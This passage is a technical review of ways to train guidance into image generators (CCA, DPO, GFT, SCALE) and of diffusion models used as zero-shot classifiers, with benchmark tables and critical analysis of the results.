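Noise contrastive estimation with shuffled negatives again gives PMI, this time by classifying whole pairs. Weighting the shuffled pairs by $\lambda$ subtracts a constant, so the best log-ratio satisfies

$$\beta h(x,c)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,c)-\log\lambda.$$

This formula has no free $f(x)$, because making an image rarer under both labels improves the mismatched term but worsens the matched one.

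The collapsed generator from the earlier example shows the difference. With the exact reference model and $\beta=1$, the plain contrast is at its minimum even when the generator produces N 99.3% of the time. But this generator gives A a probability of only 0.0068 under $c_1$, compared with 0.6 in the reference model, so the matched pair of A and $c_1$ adds about 4.5 to the two-term loss. The same pair adds 0.58 under the guided distribution.

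### Why the normaliser matters again

The separate scores bring back a problem that the plain contrast mostly avoids. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the formula requires a probability of 1.029 for A under $c_1$, which no generator can provide. Ma and Collins's binary objective has the same weakness in another form.

Chen and colleagues prove that the formula gives exactly the guided distribution if the weight $\lambda$ for instruction $c$ is $Z(c)^{1/s}$. In the example, $\lambda\approx1.357$ works for both instructions because they are mirror images, but in general $Z(c)$ varies between instructions. It is close to 1 for a vague instruction such as "a picture", which hardly changes the distribution of outputs, and larger for a distinctive one. Estimating $Z(c)$ for every instruction would be difficult, so Chen and colleagues tune a single $\lambda$ for all instructions.

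If $\lambda$ is too small, the guidance is weaker. In the example, the best normalised generator at $\lambda=0$ is the original one. At $\lambda=1$, it gives A, B and N probabilities of about 0.72, 0.03 and 0.25 under $c_1$, which is most of the way to the guided distribution. If $\lambda$ is too large, probability can go to any possible outputs that never occur in the training data. At $\lambda=2$, the best scores account for only 68% of the probability, and the remaining 32% can go to these outputs because the loss is never computed on them.

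In their experiments, changing $\lambda$ traded variety against fidelity much as changing the guidance strength does. Changing $\beta$, which should set that strength according to the derivation, was less effective and less predictable. They fixed $\beta$ at 0.02, which corresponds to $s=50$, while the ordinary guidance in their sample pictures used $s=3$. Training to the theoretical optimum would therefore have given far more extreme results than normal guidance. One pass through the data evidently stops well short of that optimum, so the theory explains the direction of the training better than its strength.

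The tuned weights are easier to reconcile with the theory. The ideal value $Z(c)^{1/s}$ is an average of $p(c|x)/p(c)$, so it can't exceed $1/p(c)$, which is 1,000 for equally common ImageNet classes. The weights in the main results range from 50 to 1,000, but the sample pictures use a weight of 10,000, which is above this limit.

### How the first results compared with DPO

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two families of autoregressive generators, LlamaGen and VAR. For the 343-million-parameter LlamaGen-L, one pass through ImageNet lowered FID without guidance from 19.07 to 3.41. Ordinary guidance gives about 3.07 on the same model. The largest VAR model improved from 5.25 to 2.54, but guidance gives 1.92, so the training recovered most of the benefit of guidance.

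Two other losses were also tried on the same matched and shuffled labels. One is DPO, which in this setting is the plain instruction contrast. The other is unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of an image under its own label and lowers it under the wrong one, without a reference model. In the table, precision measures how many generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers.

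| Model and training | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-L, original | 19.00 | 64.7 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| with DPO | 61.69 | 30.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| with unlikelihood | 12.22 | 111.6 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| with CCA | 3.43 | 288.2 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| VAR-d24, original | 6.20 | 154.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| with DPO | 7.53 | 232.6 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| with unlikelihood | 5.55 | 165.9 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
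| with CCA | 2.63 | 298.8 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

DPO ruined LlamaGen-L, even with the best of four values of $\beta$. The probability of images under their correct labels fell continuously during training, which can happen when the output marginal is free. DPO failed less obviously on VAR-d24. Precision and IS improved, but recall fell by almost half, so the images became more recognisable but less varied.

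CCA also reduced recall, from 0.67 to 0.52 on LlamaGen-L. Guidance at a similar FID has the same recall of 0.52, so the loss of variety is part of the target and doesn't indicate that CCA failed to reach it.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the weak unlikelihood results that a reference model is necessary. The small size of the weights that helped is also a simpler reason to expect a weak effect. Taken literally, the unlikelihood loss with a weight $\lambda_u$ on the wrong labels favours probabilities proportional to $p(x|c)-\lambda_u p(x)$ wherever this difference is positive. At $\lambda_u=0.1$, the top of the range that helped, the three-output generator would only move from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to about 0.63, 0.07 and 0.30. A much larger weight would be risky, because where the difference is negative, the loss has no minimum and keeps pushing the probability towards zero.

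### Why did DPO fail here and work with captions?

TPO used nearly the same paired loss on edited captions and improved Stable Diffusion 1.5. No experiment isolates the reason, so the explanations below are inferences from how the two sets of experiments differed.

Clipping is probably the most important difference. Xian and colleagues' images also deteriorated without a cap on the error under edited captions, so the unmodified loss failed in both settings. CCA also used learning rates 10 to 20 times higher than TPO's, for a full pass through ImageNet. If its DPO baseline was trained the same way, the output marginal had much more opportunity to drift.

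Using edited captions instead of random labels as negatives could help or hurt. A random ImageNet label is almost always impossible for the image, as "fire truck" is for a photograph of a goldfish, so DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two labels. Some edited captions still fit the picture, so the best gap for those is small. But near-miss captions may cause more likelihood displacement.

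The supervised warm-up in TPO looks like a weaker explanation. It adapted the generator to the training images before contrastive training began, but LlamaGen had already been trained on ImageNet, so its reference model was also adapted to the data.

Differences in testing may have hidden some damage in TPO. Xian and colleagues generated their test pictures with a guidance scale of 7.5, or $s=6.5$ under the usual convention, while the DPO results in the table use no guidance. If training multiplies the probability of a picture by the same factor with every caption and with no caption, the guided distribution contains that factor only once, because the conditional and unconditional terms mostly cancel. But if the factor depends on the caption and the unconditional prediction stays the same, guidance raises the factor to the power of 7.5. Guidance can therefore amplify what the model learned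 from the contrast while giving little extra weight to drift in the marginal.

The metrics also differed. FID and recall can detect when a generator has become repetitive, but win rates on CLIP or PickScore can't, because those metrics score each image separately. A useful test would be to run TPO with and without clipping, sample without guidance, and measure recall.

### Reaching the target without negative instructions

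Contrasting instructions turned out not to be the best way of training guidance into a generator. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, a paper with the same lead author as CCA, went back to ordinary likelihood training. Their method, Guidance-Free Training (GFT), rearranges the guidance formula so that the ordinary prediction becomes a mixture:

$$\epsilon_{\text{ordinary}}(x_t,c)=\frac{1}{1+s}\,\epsilon_{\text{guided}}(x_t,c)+\frac{s}{1+s}\,\epsilon(x_t).$$

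The network supplies the guided prediction, and the usual denoising loss applies to the mixture. The mixture matches real images only if the guided prediction exaggerates the instruction by the right amount. Autoregressive models mix next-token scores in the same way. In the three-output example with $s=1$, taking the geometric mean of the guided probabilities (0.758, 0.021, 0.221) and the marginal ones (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) and rescaling gives the true distribution (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

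GFT needs no shuffled labels, and its loss determines the output marginal. It lowered the FID of the largest LlamaGen model to 2.21, compared with 2.69 for CCA, and that of the largest VAR model to 1.91, compared with 2.54. Each CCA update took 1.69 times as long as a GFT update. GFT also works for diffusion models, where CCA does not directly apply because it needs exact log-probabilities.

*SCALE* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2026) questions the target itself. It argues that guidance ties picture quality to agreement with the instruction, so a user who wants sharper pictures also gets more stereotyped ones. Its method keeps GFT's mixture and adds a second contrast, between the network's predictions on a real image and on a version the network generated. The method replaces only about 20% of the real image's patches with generated ones, because a poor generated image would make the comparison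 unreliable.

| Training of LlamaGen-L | FID | IS | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 3.43 | 288.2 | 0.52 |
| GFT | 2.88 | 238.4 | not reported |
| SCALE | 2.58 | 253.0 | 0.55 |

SCALE has the best FID and slightly more variety than CCA. CCA does better only on IS, which rewards recognisable pictures. The extra contrast varies the output, not the instruction, so we can infer little from its success about whether the model learns an instruction posterior. On the diffusion model DiT-XL/2, FID improved from 1.99 with GFT to 1.87, while recall stayed at 0.60.

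Hur and colleagues ran a side experiment that bears on the puzzle about DPO. Diffusion-DPO barely improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 when they sampled without guidance, and they conclude that DPO for images relies heavily on guidance. They trained on pairs of images, not pairs of captions, but the result makes it more plausible that TPO's gains also depended partly on guided sampling.

### An older precedent in speech recognition

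Engineers trained generative models through the instruction posterior long before diffusion models existed. Older speech recognisers contain a model $p(x|c)$ of the sound $x$ that a sequence of words $c$ would produce. Ordinary training makes each recording more probable given its own transcript. *Maximum mutual information* (MMI) training instead maximises the posterior of the correct transcript, which *GMM-Free Flat Start Sequence-Discriminative DNN Training* (2016) writes as

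$$\sum_i\log\frac{p(x_i|c_i)^{\kappa}\,p(c_i)}{\sum_{c'}p(x_i|c')^{\kappa}\,p(c')}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the weight of the sound relative to the prior probability of the words. The sum in the denominator covers rival transcripts that the recogniser scores as plausible for the recording. MMI is thus an instruction contrast with many hard negatives, each weighted by the probability the current model gives it.

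Researchers used maximum mutual information (MMI) training because their models didn't describe the data correctly. *Large Vocabulary Arabic Online Handwriting Recognition System* (2014) explains, for a similar recogniser, that maximum likelihood is optimal only if the model is correct, the data are unlimited and training finds the true maximum. When these conditions don't hold, it can be better to use the model's limited capacity to distinguish between transcripts. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) reports that MMI can outperform maximum likelihood at recognition.

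This success supports using a generator as a classifier, but not the claim that the training improves generation. Multiplying $p(x|c)$ by any function of the sound leaves both the MMI objective and the plain instruction contrast unchanged. This invariance does not harm a recogniser, because a recogniser does not have to produce speech.

### Generators that please a classifier

Auxiliary-classifier GANs (AC-GANs) use the posterior to improve generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. An AC-GAN adds a classifier that predicts each image's label, and rewards the generator when the prediction matches the label the generator was given.

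The images were easy to recognise, but those within each class looked too much alike. In *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019), Gong and colleagues traced the problem to a missing entropy term. Write $q$ for the distribution of generated images and their labels, and $C(c|x)$ for the classifier's estimate of the label. The generator's classification loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_q\log C(c|x)=\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,C(c|x)\big)+H_q(c|x).$$

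The first part is zero when labels are as predictable from generated images as the classifier's probabilities imply. The second part, the conditional entropy, is how uncertain the label remains once the image is known. To match the real distribution, the generator should reduce only the first part. But it can also lower the AC-GAN loss by reducing the second part, avoiding images that could belong to more than one class.

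In the three-output example, a generator trained only to minimize classification loss under an exact classifier would produce A every time under $c_1$. Its loss would be 0.15, compared with 0.495 for the true generator. Guidance also approaches always producing A as $s$ grows, but at moderate strength the factor $p(x|c)$ keeps some probability on N.

Gong and colleagues restored the missing entropy term by adding a second classifier, trained only on generated images, which the generator is trained to confuse. However, *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) proves that with ideal classifiers the combined objective is contradictory, because it brings the joint distribution of images and labels closer to the real one but pushes the marginal distribution of generated images away from that of real images.

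The idea has returned in newer generators. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to obtain an implicit classifier from a flow-matching model, then passes the classifier's gradient back through the generator during training. The paper also identifies many earlier techniques for conditional GANs as hidden forms of classifier guidance.

Instruction contrasts carry a somewhat different risk from AC-GANs. An AC-GAN computes its classification loss on the generator's own images, so the generator can lower the loss by no longer producing ambiguous ones. An instruction contrast uses images from a fixed dataset, so ambiguous images stay in the data even if the generator rarely produces them. The plain contrast therefore doesn't directly reward the generator for producing them less often, though it doesn't prevent this either.

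## How good is the classifier inside a diffusion model before such training?

The more accurate a generator's instruction posterior is before preference training, the less is left for an instruction contrast to teach. Researchers have measured this accuracy by using image generators as classifiers without further training. The results range from near-perfect to no better than guessing, depending on the task, the source of the images and how the denoising errors are added up.

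### From denoising errors to a choice of prompt

A diffusion classifier, as Li and colleagues set it up, works as follows:

1. Write one prompt for each possible answer.
2. Pick a noise level and a random draw of noise, and blend the noise into the image.
3. Run the network on this noisy image once for each prompt, and record the squared error of each noise prediction.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and draws, always using the same ones for every prompt.
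5. Average the errors for each prompt, and choose the prompt with the lowest average.

The errors in the following example are invented. The image shows a dog to the left of a chair, and each row is one draw of noise.

| Noise level (out of 1,000) | "a dog left of a chair" | "a dog right of a chair" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.312 | 0.310 | −0.002 |
| 400 | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.002 |
| 600 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
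| 800 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.003 |

The classifier correctly chooses "left of", but only by 0.003, while the individual errors range from 0.032 to 0.312. If it had used the first two rows for "left of" and the last two for "right of", the average errors would have been 0.232 and 0.062, and it would have wrongly chosen "right of" by 0.170.

Most of the evidence about which prompt fits a picture comes from intermediate noise levels. At low levels the picture is so clear that the prompt hardly helps the network remove the noise, and at very high levels too little of the picture remains to check the prompt against. When Li and colleagues classified photographs of pets using a single noise level, a level of about 500 worked best.

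The plain average omits a small term in the likelihood bound and weights all noise levels equally, which the bound does not. With DiT-XL/2, equal weights gave 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, while the bound's weights gave 74.0%. The weighting can also change the result in individual cases. In the example, "right of" would win if the first row counted ten times as much as each of the others.

The classifier also treats all prompts as equally common, and it always picks one from its list, even if they are all wrong.

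The averages also don't give trustworthy probabilities. Putting 0.144 and 0.147 into Bayes' rule gives "left of" a probability of 50.1%. But Stable Diffusion encodes a 512-pixel image as 16,384 numbers, and summing the errors over them instead of averaging would widen the gap to about 49, making "left of" practically certain. The accuracy figures in this section therefore measure only how often the right prompt ranks first, not whether the instruction posterior is well calibrated.

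The method is slow because every prompt needs its own runs of the network. For 37 breeds of pet, Li and colleagues try each prompt 25 times, keep the best five, and try each of those 225 more times. This takes 2,050 runs instead of the 9,250 needed to try every prompt 250 times, or 18 seconds per photograph on one graphics card. An image with 1,000 possible classes takes about 1,000 seconds. Speed matters much less for an instruction contrast, which compares only two instructions at a time.

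### The first tests

Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to classify ImageNet images with 61.4% accuracy, without training on ImageNet's labels. An early version of CLIP scored 58.2%, and a much larger model from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, scored 76.8%.

The generator did better on Winoground, a test with two images and two captions per example. The captions use the same words in different orders, such as "some grass in a mug" and "a mug in some grass". A model must choose the right caption for both images, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The diffusion classifier scored 38.5% and OpenCLIP 33.0%. Since Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses that OpenCLIP model to encode its prompts, Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the generator connects words with the image.

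Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, also tested Imagen, Google's image generator. On pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the texture of elephant skin, Imagen identified the shape 84.4% of the time and CLIP 51.6%. Imagen also distinguished prompts like "a yellow sphere and a gray cube" from versions with the colours swapped. It was right on every example, while CLIP scored 54%, close to guessing. But when the prompts named only one object, as in "a yellow sphere" against "a gray sphere", Imagen's accuracy fell to 73%. It often chose the colour of the larger object.

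Imagen first generates a 64×64-pixel picture and then enlarges it with two more diffusion models. Clark and Jaini found that the enlarging models were poor classifiers, because they rely on the small picture and make little use of the prompt.

Choosing an image for a given caption was harder than choosing a caption for a given image. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion 2.1 could pick the photograph that matched a caption out of ten. Picking the image with the lowest denoising error gave 11.1% accuracy, about the same as guessing, because the image that was easiest to denoise tended to be picked whatever the caption. Subtracting each image's error without a caption from its error with the caption raised accuracy to 61.5%.

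The corrected score estimates PMI. The correction is necessary here because the output marginal differs between images. Contrasting two instructions doesn't require it, since both share the same image.

### Thirty-three tasks

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test. It evaluates Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium (SD3-m) on 33 tasks from ten existing benchmarks. SD3-m, released in 2024, is much better than the other two at generating scenes with several objects. It uses flow matching, so Jeong and colleagues converted its predictions into predictions of noise. They averaged the errors at 30 evenly spaced noise levels.

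The table gives accuracy in percent on some of the tasks. OpenCLIP is the same large model as in the Winoground comparison.

| Task and benchmark | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD3-m | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations, VisMin | 19 | 13 | 44 | 9 |
| Relative position, SPEC | 30 | 29 | 43 | 28 |
| Position, WhatsUp B | 27 | 28 | 37 | 27 |
| Counting, VisMin | 36 | 39 | 26 | 65 |
| Counting, SPEC | 20 | 23 | 18 | 42 |
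| Colour binding, CLEVR | 63 | 81 | 57 | 52 |
| Attributes, VisMin | 73 | 70 | 57 | 82 |
| Objects, VisMin | 79 | 80 | 46 | 91 |
| Objects, SugarCrepe | 85 | 87 | 72 | 92 |

SD3-m judged position best, but CLIP models usually did better in the other categories, and much better in counting. Jeong and colleagues write in their introduction that diffusion models often outperform CLIP, but their results support this mainly for spatial relations and a few attribute tasks, such as matching colours to shapes. Beating CLIP at spatial relations is also easy, because OpenCLIP scores well below the 25% that guessing would give on VisMin, which requires two right answers per example. SD3-m still fails on more than half of the examples.

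SD3-m, the stronger generator, was the worse classifier, averaging 39% compared with 43% for the earlier versions. Similarly, Krojer and colleagues had expected Stable Diffusion XL to do better than version 2.1, but it scored lower on all but three subtasks. Stable Diffusion XL also gave different candidates exactly the same score far more often. Rounding may have contributed to these ties, since Jeong and colleagues found it important to compute errors at 32-bit precision to avoid them.

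FLUX scored 24% on VisMin's spatial relations and 15% on SPEC's counting task, both lower than SD3-m. However, FLUX is a distilled model, and Jeong and colleagues point out that such models are hard to assess without guidance.

### Testing generators on their own images

A generator might be good at classifying only the kinds of image it can produce. To test this, Jeong and colleagues built Self-Bench from the prompts in GenEval. Each model generated four images per prompt, with a guidance scale of 9, and three annotators checked them. The classifier then had to pick the original prompt from a list that covered, for example, four positions, four counts, ten colours or 80 objects.

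The next table shows accuracy in percent on images that all three annotators accepted. "Colour attribution" means assigning the right colour to each of two objects.

| Task | SD 2.0 on its own images | SD 2.0 on SD3-m's images | SD3-m on its own images | SD3-m on SD 2.0's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 100 | 99 | 100 | 87 |
| Two objects | 98 | 92 | 98 | 63 |
| Colours | 98 | 87 | 98 | 90 |
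| Colour attribution | 88 | 63 | 95 | 53 |
| Position | 84 | 34 | 89 | 42 |
| Counting | 95 | 61 | 91 | 57 |

SD3-m's accuracy fell the most when it classified images from the two earlier models instead of its own. Averaged over both models' images, the drop was 38 points for two objects and about 40 for colour attribution. But when models classified their own images, better generators were also better classifiers, with a correlation of 0.77.

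Some of the samples are tiny, with only 19 of SD 2.0's 400 position images and six of SD 1.5's passing the check. The comparison in the other direction is more reliable, because 113 of SD3-m's position images passed. SD 2.0 identified the prompt for 34% of them, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Part of SD3-m's weakness also comes from measuring it with too few noise levels. In a separate comparison, using 100 levels instead of 30 raised its accuracy on SD 2.0's two-object images from 57% to 78%.

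High accuracy on a model's own images is weak evidence that the model represents the world well. If an image is a random sample from $p(x|c)$ and the assumed prior is right, no classifier can do better on average than the one derived from that same $p(x|c)$, however badly the model represents the world. Guidance makes the test even easier because it favours recognisable images.

Self-Bench also shows how far recognising an instruction can diverge from following it. Annotators accepted only 18 of the 400 images that SD 1.5 made for colour attribution, yet SD 1.5 picked the right prompt for 56% of the 400, or about 224 images. At least 206 of those were images that at least one annotator had judged wrong or ambiguous. Its accuracy was higher on the accepted images, at 83%, so the classifier responds to whether the picture fits the prompt.

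### Changing the weights of the noise levels

SD3-m's denoising errors contain more information about the prompt than their plain average does. When Jeong and colleagues tested noise levels one at a time on SD 2.0's images, SD3-m gave almost no right answers at more than half of the levels, while every level was somewhat useful for SD 2.0.

They therefore learned how much weight each noise level should get. For each real benchmark, they computed the errors at 100 noise levels, fitted a smooth curve of weights on 5% of the data, used another 5% for validation, and tested on the rest. The generator itself stayed unchanged. These are the gains in percentage points:

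| Task | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD3-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding, CLEVR | 9 | 8 | 35 |
| Spatial relations, CLEVR | −3 | 2 | 16 |
| Position, WhatsUp A | −1 | 4 | 12 |
| Position, WhatsUp B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Counting, SPEC | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Spatial relations, COCO photographs | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Spatial relations, Visual Genome photographs | 5 | 1 | 5 |

SD3-m rose from 63% to 98% on the test portion of CLEVR's colour-binding task and from 30% to 42% on WhatsUp A. With the new weights, it beat both earlier models on the tasks tested, but most of its other gains were only four or five percentage points.

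Jeong and colleagues interpret the new weights as partly closing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Their evidence is that SD3-m gained more on benchmarks whose images differed more from its own, as measured by CLIP. This pattern comes from only seven tasks, and the two from CLEVR account for much of it. Teaching SD3-m a new word for each benchmark's visual style barely helped. It raised WhatsUp A by three points and lowered CLEVR by two, so unfamiliar style is probably not the whole problem.

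An even larger improvement, on Self-Bench, is less trustworthy because Jeong and colleagues fitted and tested the weights on the same data. Accuracy for SD3-m on other models' position images rose from 33% to 95%, which they call an upper bound. If they used only the accepted images, as in most of their analysis, they fitted about 100 weights to 25 images.

No fixed set of weights seems to suit every model and task. Clark and Jaini used $\exp(-7t)$, with $t$ from 0 to 1, for all their experiments. Jeong and colleagues found that, for SD3-m, these weights did worse than equal weights on eight of nine tasks but raised colour-binding accuracy from 60% to 75%. The comparison may not be exact, because Clark and Jaini multiply the weights by the error in the predicted clean image, while the formulas in Jeong and colleagues' paper use the error in the predicted noise. Converting one error into the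 other changes how much each noise level counts.

Ordinary training therefore already gives a generator a classifier of instructions, and contrasting instructions can at most sharpen or correct it. Reweighting is a useful control for measuring that improvement. If reweighting with a few labelled examples improves the classifier as much in a generator trained without the contrast, the contrast may only have made existing information easier to read.

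The generator's familiarity with the images is another possible confounder. Neither TPO nor CPO used the generator's own images as its fixed outputs. The untrained classifier probably has the most room to improve on unfamiliar images, but ordinary fine-tuning on them could also help. A fair test would compare contrasting instructions with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images.

### Large objects, backgrounds and other shortcuts

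In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Stable Diffusion 2, used as a classifier, relies on shortcuts that give the right answer for the wrong reason. They compared it with the OpenCLIP model that shares its text encoder.

In one test, each scene contained two to five objects, one noticeably larger than the rest, and the wrong caption changed a single object. When it changed the largest object, which the true caption named first, Stable Diffusion chose the true caption 95% of the time. When it changed a smaller object and the true caption named the largest one last, accuracy fell to 59%. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 77%. Fathi and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's drop mainly to object size, because word order hardly affected where in the image the denoising error occurred. The error is a total over the whole image,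 so a mistake about a small object changes it only slightly.

Changing the background also lowered accuracy. Stable Diffusion recognised 91% of objects in the original photographs, but 77% when the background's colour was changed and 72% when its texture was changed. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 98% to 92% and 90%. Fathi and colleagues also present heatmaps in which most of the error lies in the background. The heatmaps are weaker evidence than the accuracy drops, because error that is the same under every prompt cancels when the prompts are compared.

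Stable Diffusion was less likely than OpenCLIP to attach a property to the wrong object. When shown two fruits in their natural colours, it gave the queried fruit the other one's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. It still did poorly, answering only 21% correctly. The paper states that Stable Diffusion was also more accurate than OpenCLIP in every category, but it reports accuracy on materials of 7.9% for Stable Diffusion and 25.9% for OpenCLIP.

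Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same weaknesses and was less accurate overall. It recognised only 42% of the objects in the original photographs, which fits the low scores Jeong and colleagues found for SD3-m.

Other experiments suggest that generative training can protect against shortcuts. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained generators from scratch on labelled datasets and compared them with ordinary classifiers trained on the same data. In one dataset, Waterbirds, most training photographs show water birds against water and land birds against land. On the group of images each model found hardest, the generator scored 79.4% and the standard classifier 32.2%. The generator also did best on the shifted or hardest test groups of four other datasets, though on CelebA it beat the best alternative by only half a point.

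The two papers' results are compatible because they make different comparisons. OpenCLIP learned from a huge and varied collection of captioned images, so it is a much stronger baseline than a classifier trained on only one biased dataset. Li, Kumar and Pathak's generators also learned from exactly the labels used in the test, while Stable Diffusion learned from web captions.

Their most informative experiment used a language model and online comments labelled as toxic or not. Here the label is the instruction and the comment is the output. Placing the label before the comment trains the model to predict the comment from the label, as a generator would. Placing it after the comment trains the model to predict the comment and then the label. With the same architecture, accuracy on the hardest group of comments was 61.4% with the label first and 35.4% with it last. On ordinary test comments,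 however, accuracy was lower with the label first, at 79.8% compared with 91.7%.

Li, Kumar and Pathak explain the difference through the gradients. Once a shortcut separates most training examples, a discriminative loss has little left to correct, and they saw its gradient on the majority of comments quickly vanish. A generative loss still gives a signal, because the model can always make a comment more probable. But in a simplified problem with Gaussian data, the generative method lost its advantage when they made the relevant feature noisier.

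The loss for contrasting instructions is discriminative, even though it is computed from a generator's likelihoods. Its gradient shrinks once any feature separates the two instructions, even if that feature is only the editor's style or the colour of a large background. Contrastive training could therefore make the classifier more accurate on pairs like those in the training data, but weaken the resistance to shortcuts it gained from ordinary training. This is another reason to keep the ordinary generative loss alongside the contrastive one, and to test the trained model on instructions from a different source.

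## Does the training improve the classifier, and does a better classifier generate better images?

Contrasting instructions might improve a generator by making its implicit classifier more accurate, which would then lead to images that match their prompts better. Either step can fail on its own. The three-output generator classified perfectly while producing the neutral output 99% of the time. A generator's images can also improve for reasons unrelated to recognising captions.

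### Fine-tuning on hard negatives

Krojer and colleagues came closest to measuring both steps in one model. After testing Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a classifier, they fine-tuned it on captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. Training lowered the denoising error for matching pairs of photographs and captions and raised it, up to a threshold, for mismatched pairs. They made some mismatched pairs by swapping words in the caption and others by substituting a similar-looking photograph, so the training contrasted both instructions and outputs.

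The table shows accuracy in percent on CLEVR, whose computer-drawn blocks and balls look nothing like the training photographs.

| CLEVR task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matching sizes to two objects | 61.1 | 70.2 |
| Matching colours to two objects | 84.5 | 86.9 |
| Shape of the object with a given colour | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| Colour of the object with a given shape | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| Recognising a colour | 89.1 | 93.5 |
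| Recognising a shape | 85.3 | 89.4 |
| Left or right | 43.9 | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.9 | 73.3 |

Accuracy rose on all seven tasks, though the model still did no better than chance at telling left from right. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning as a whole improved the classifier, but weaker evidence that the contrast helped. Krojer and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on the matching pairs alone, and the version with mismatched pairs did not beat it on every task in their benchmark.

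They also tried removing the threshold. Accuracy at picking a true caption over scrambled versions of it rose to 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for the best model trained with the threshold. But accuracy at identifying pet breeds fell to 53.2%, below the original model's 60.9%, and before the end of the first pass through the data, accuracy had fallen to chance on every task. A scrambled caption is easy to spot from its grammar, so part of the gain on captions may come from penalising odd wording.

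To test generation, one of the researchers compared pictures from the original and fine-tuned models without knowing which was which. The 104 prompts tested colours, counts and positions, with two pictures per prompt from each model. The fine-tuned model matched the prompt better in 60 comparisons and the original in 33, with 115 ties. Against the version trained only on matching pairs, the fine-tuned model did better in 50 comparisons and worse in 38. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. So the fine-tuning improved both accuracy and generation, but we can't tell how much the mismatched pairs contributed to either.

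### A wider gap is not higher accuracy

TDPO and TKTO scored higher than almost all the other models that Xian and colleagues tested on their implicit preference score, which is the average amount by which denoising error is higher with an edited caption than with the true one. But this average can rise while accuracy, the share of images for which the true caption gives the lower error, falls. Suppose the gap in error is 2 for seven images out of ten and −1 for the other three. The average gap is 1.1 and accuracy is 70%. If training changes the gap to 5 for six images and −2 for the other four, the average doubles to 2.2 but accuracy falls to 60%. Xian and colleagues could have estimated accuracy from the same measurements by counting how often the gap was positive, though three draws of noise per image would make many individual results unreliable.

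They then plotted the score against metrics that predict human preferences, and found that models with higher scores also did better on the metrics. (Their appendix calls this correlation negative but describes the same upward relationship, so "negative" is probably a slip.) They don't give a correlation coefficient. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of them were trained on the same DALL·E 3 pictures, and two were trained specifically to widen the gap that the score measures. Fine-tuning on better pictures could raise both the score and the metrics without either causing the other.

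Their results on an aesthetic score make such a common cause more plausible. The win rate over the original model rose from 73.5% after the supervised first stage to 79.0% after TDPO on PartiPrompts, and from 58.8% to 70.6% on prompts from the Open Image Preferences dataset. Aesthetic scorers normally rate a picture without reading its prompt, so a better match to the prompt can't directly explain these gains. TDPO seems to have changed the pictures' general look as well.

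### Training a few tokens on other images' captions

In *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) contrast each image's caption with the captions of other images in the batch. Their method, SoftREPA, freezes the generator and trains only *soft tokens*, adjustable vectors placed in front of the caption's representation in several layers of the network. The tokens add fewer than a million parameters and increase the time to generate an image by about 1% at most.

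For an image $x$ with caption $c^+$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp s(x,c^+)}{\sum_j\exp s(x,c_j)},\qquad s(x,c)=\exp\big(-e(x,c)/\tau(t)\big),$$

where the sum covers $c^+$ and the other captions, and $\tau(t)$ is a scale that depends on the noise level. This has the form of Ma and Collins's ranking objective with several negatives. The outer exponential in $s$ keeps every score between 0 and 1. Without it, Lee and colleagues found that training could become unstable, much as TPO did without clipping.

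They trained the tokens on COCO and tested three generators on 5,000 COCO validation examples. ImageReward and CLIP are multiplied by 100.

| Generator | ImageReward | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 17.72 | 26.40 | 24.59 |
| with SoftREPA | 32.89 | 27.33 | 23.43 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 75.06 | 26.76 | 24.69 |
| with SoftREPA | 85.29 | 26.80 | 26.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 94.27 | 26.30 | 31.59 |
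| with SoftREPA | 108.5 | 26.91 | 36.21 |

ImageReward rose for all three generators, but FID got worse for the two newer ones, even though the tokens had been trained on photographs from the same dataset. FID worsened most for Stable Diffusion 3, the only one trained on the contrast alone. Lee and colleagues added a small amount of the ordinary denoising loss for the other two. That loss may keep the output marginal from shifting, which would explain the difference, but the generators differ in too many other ways to be sure.

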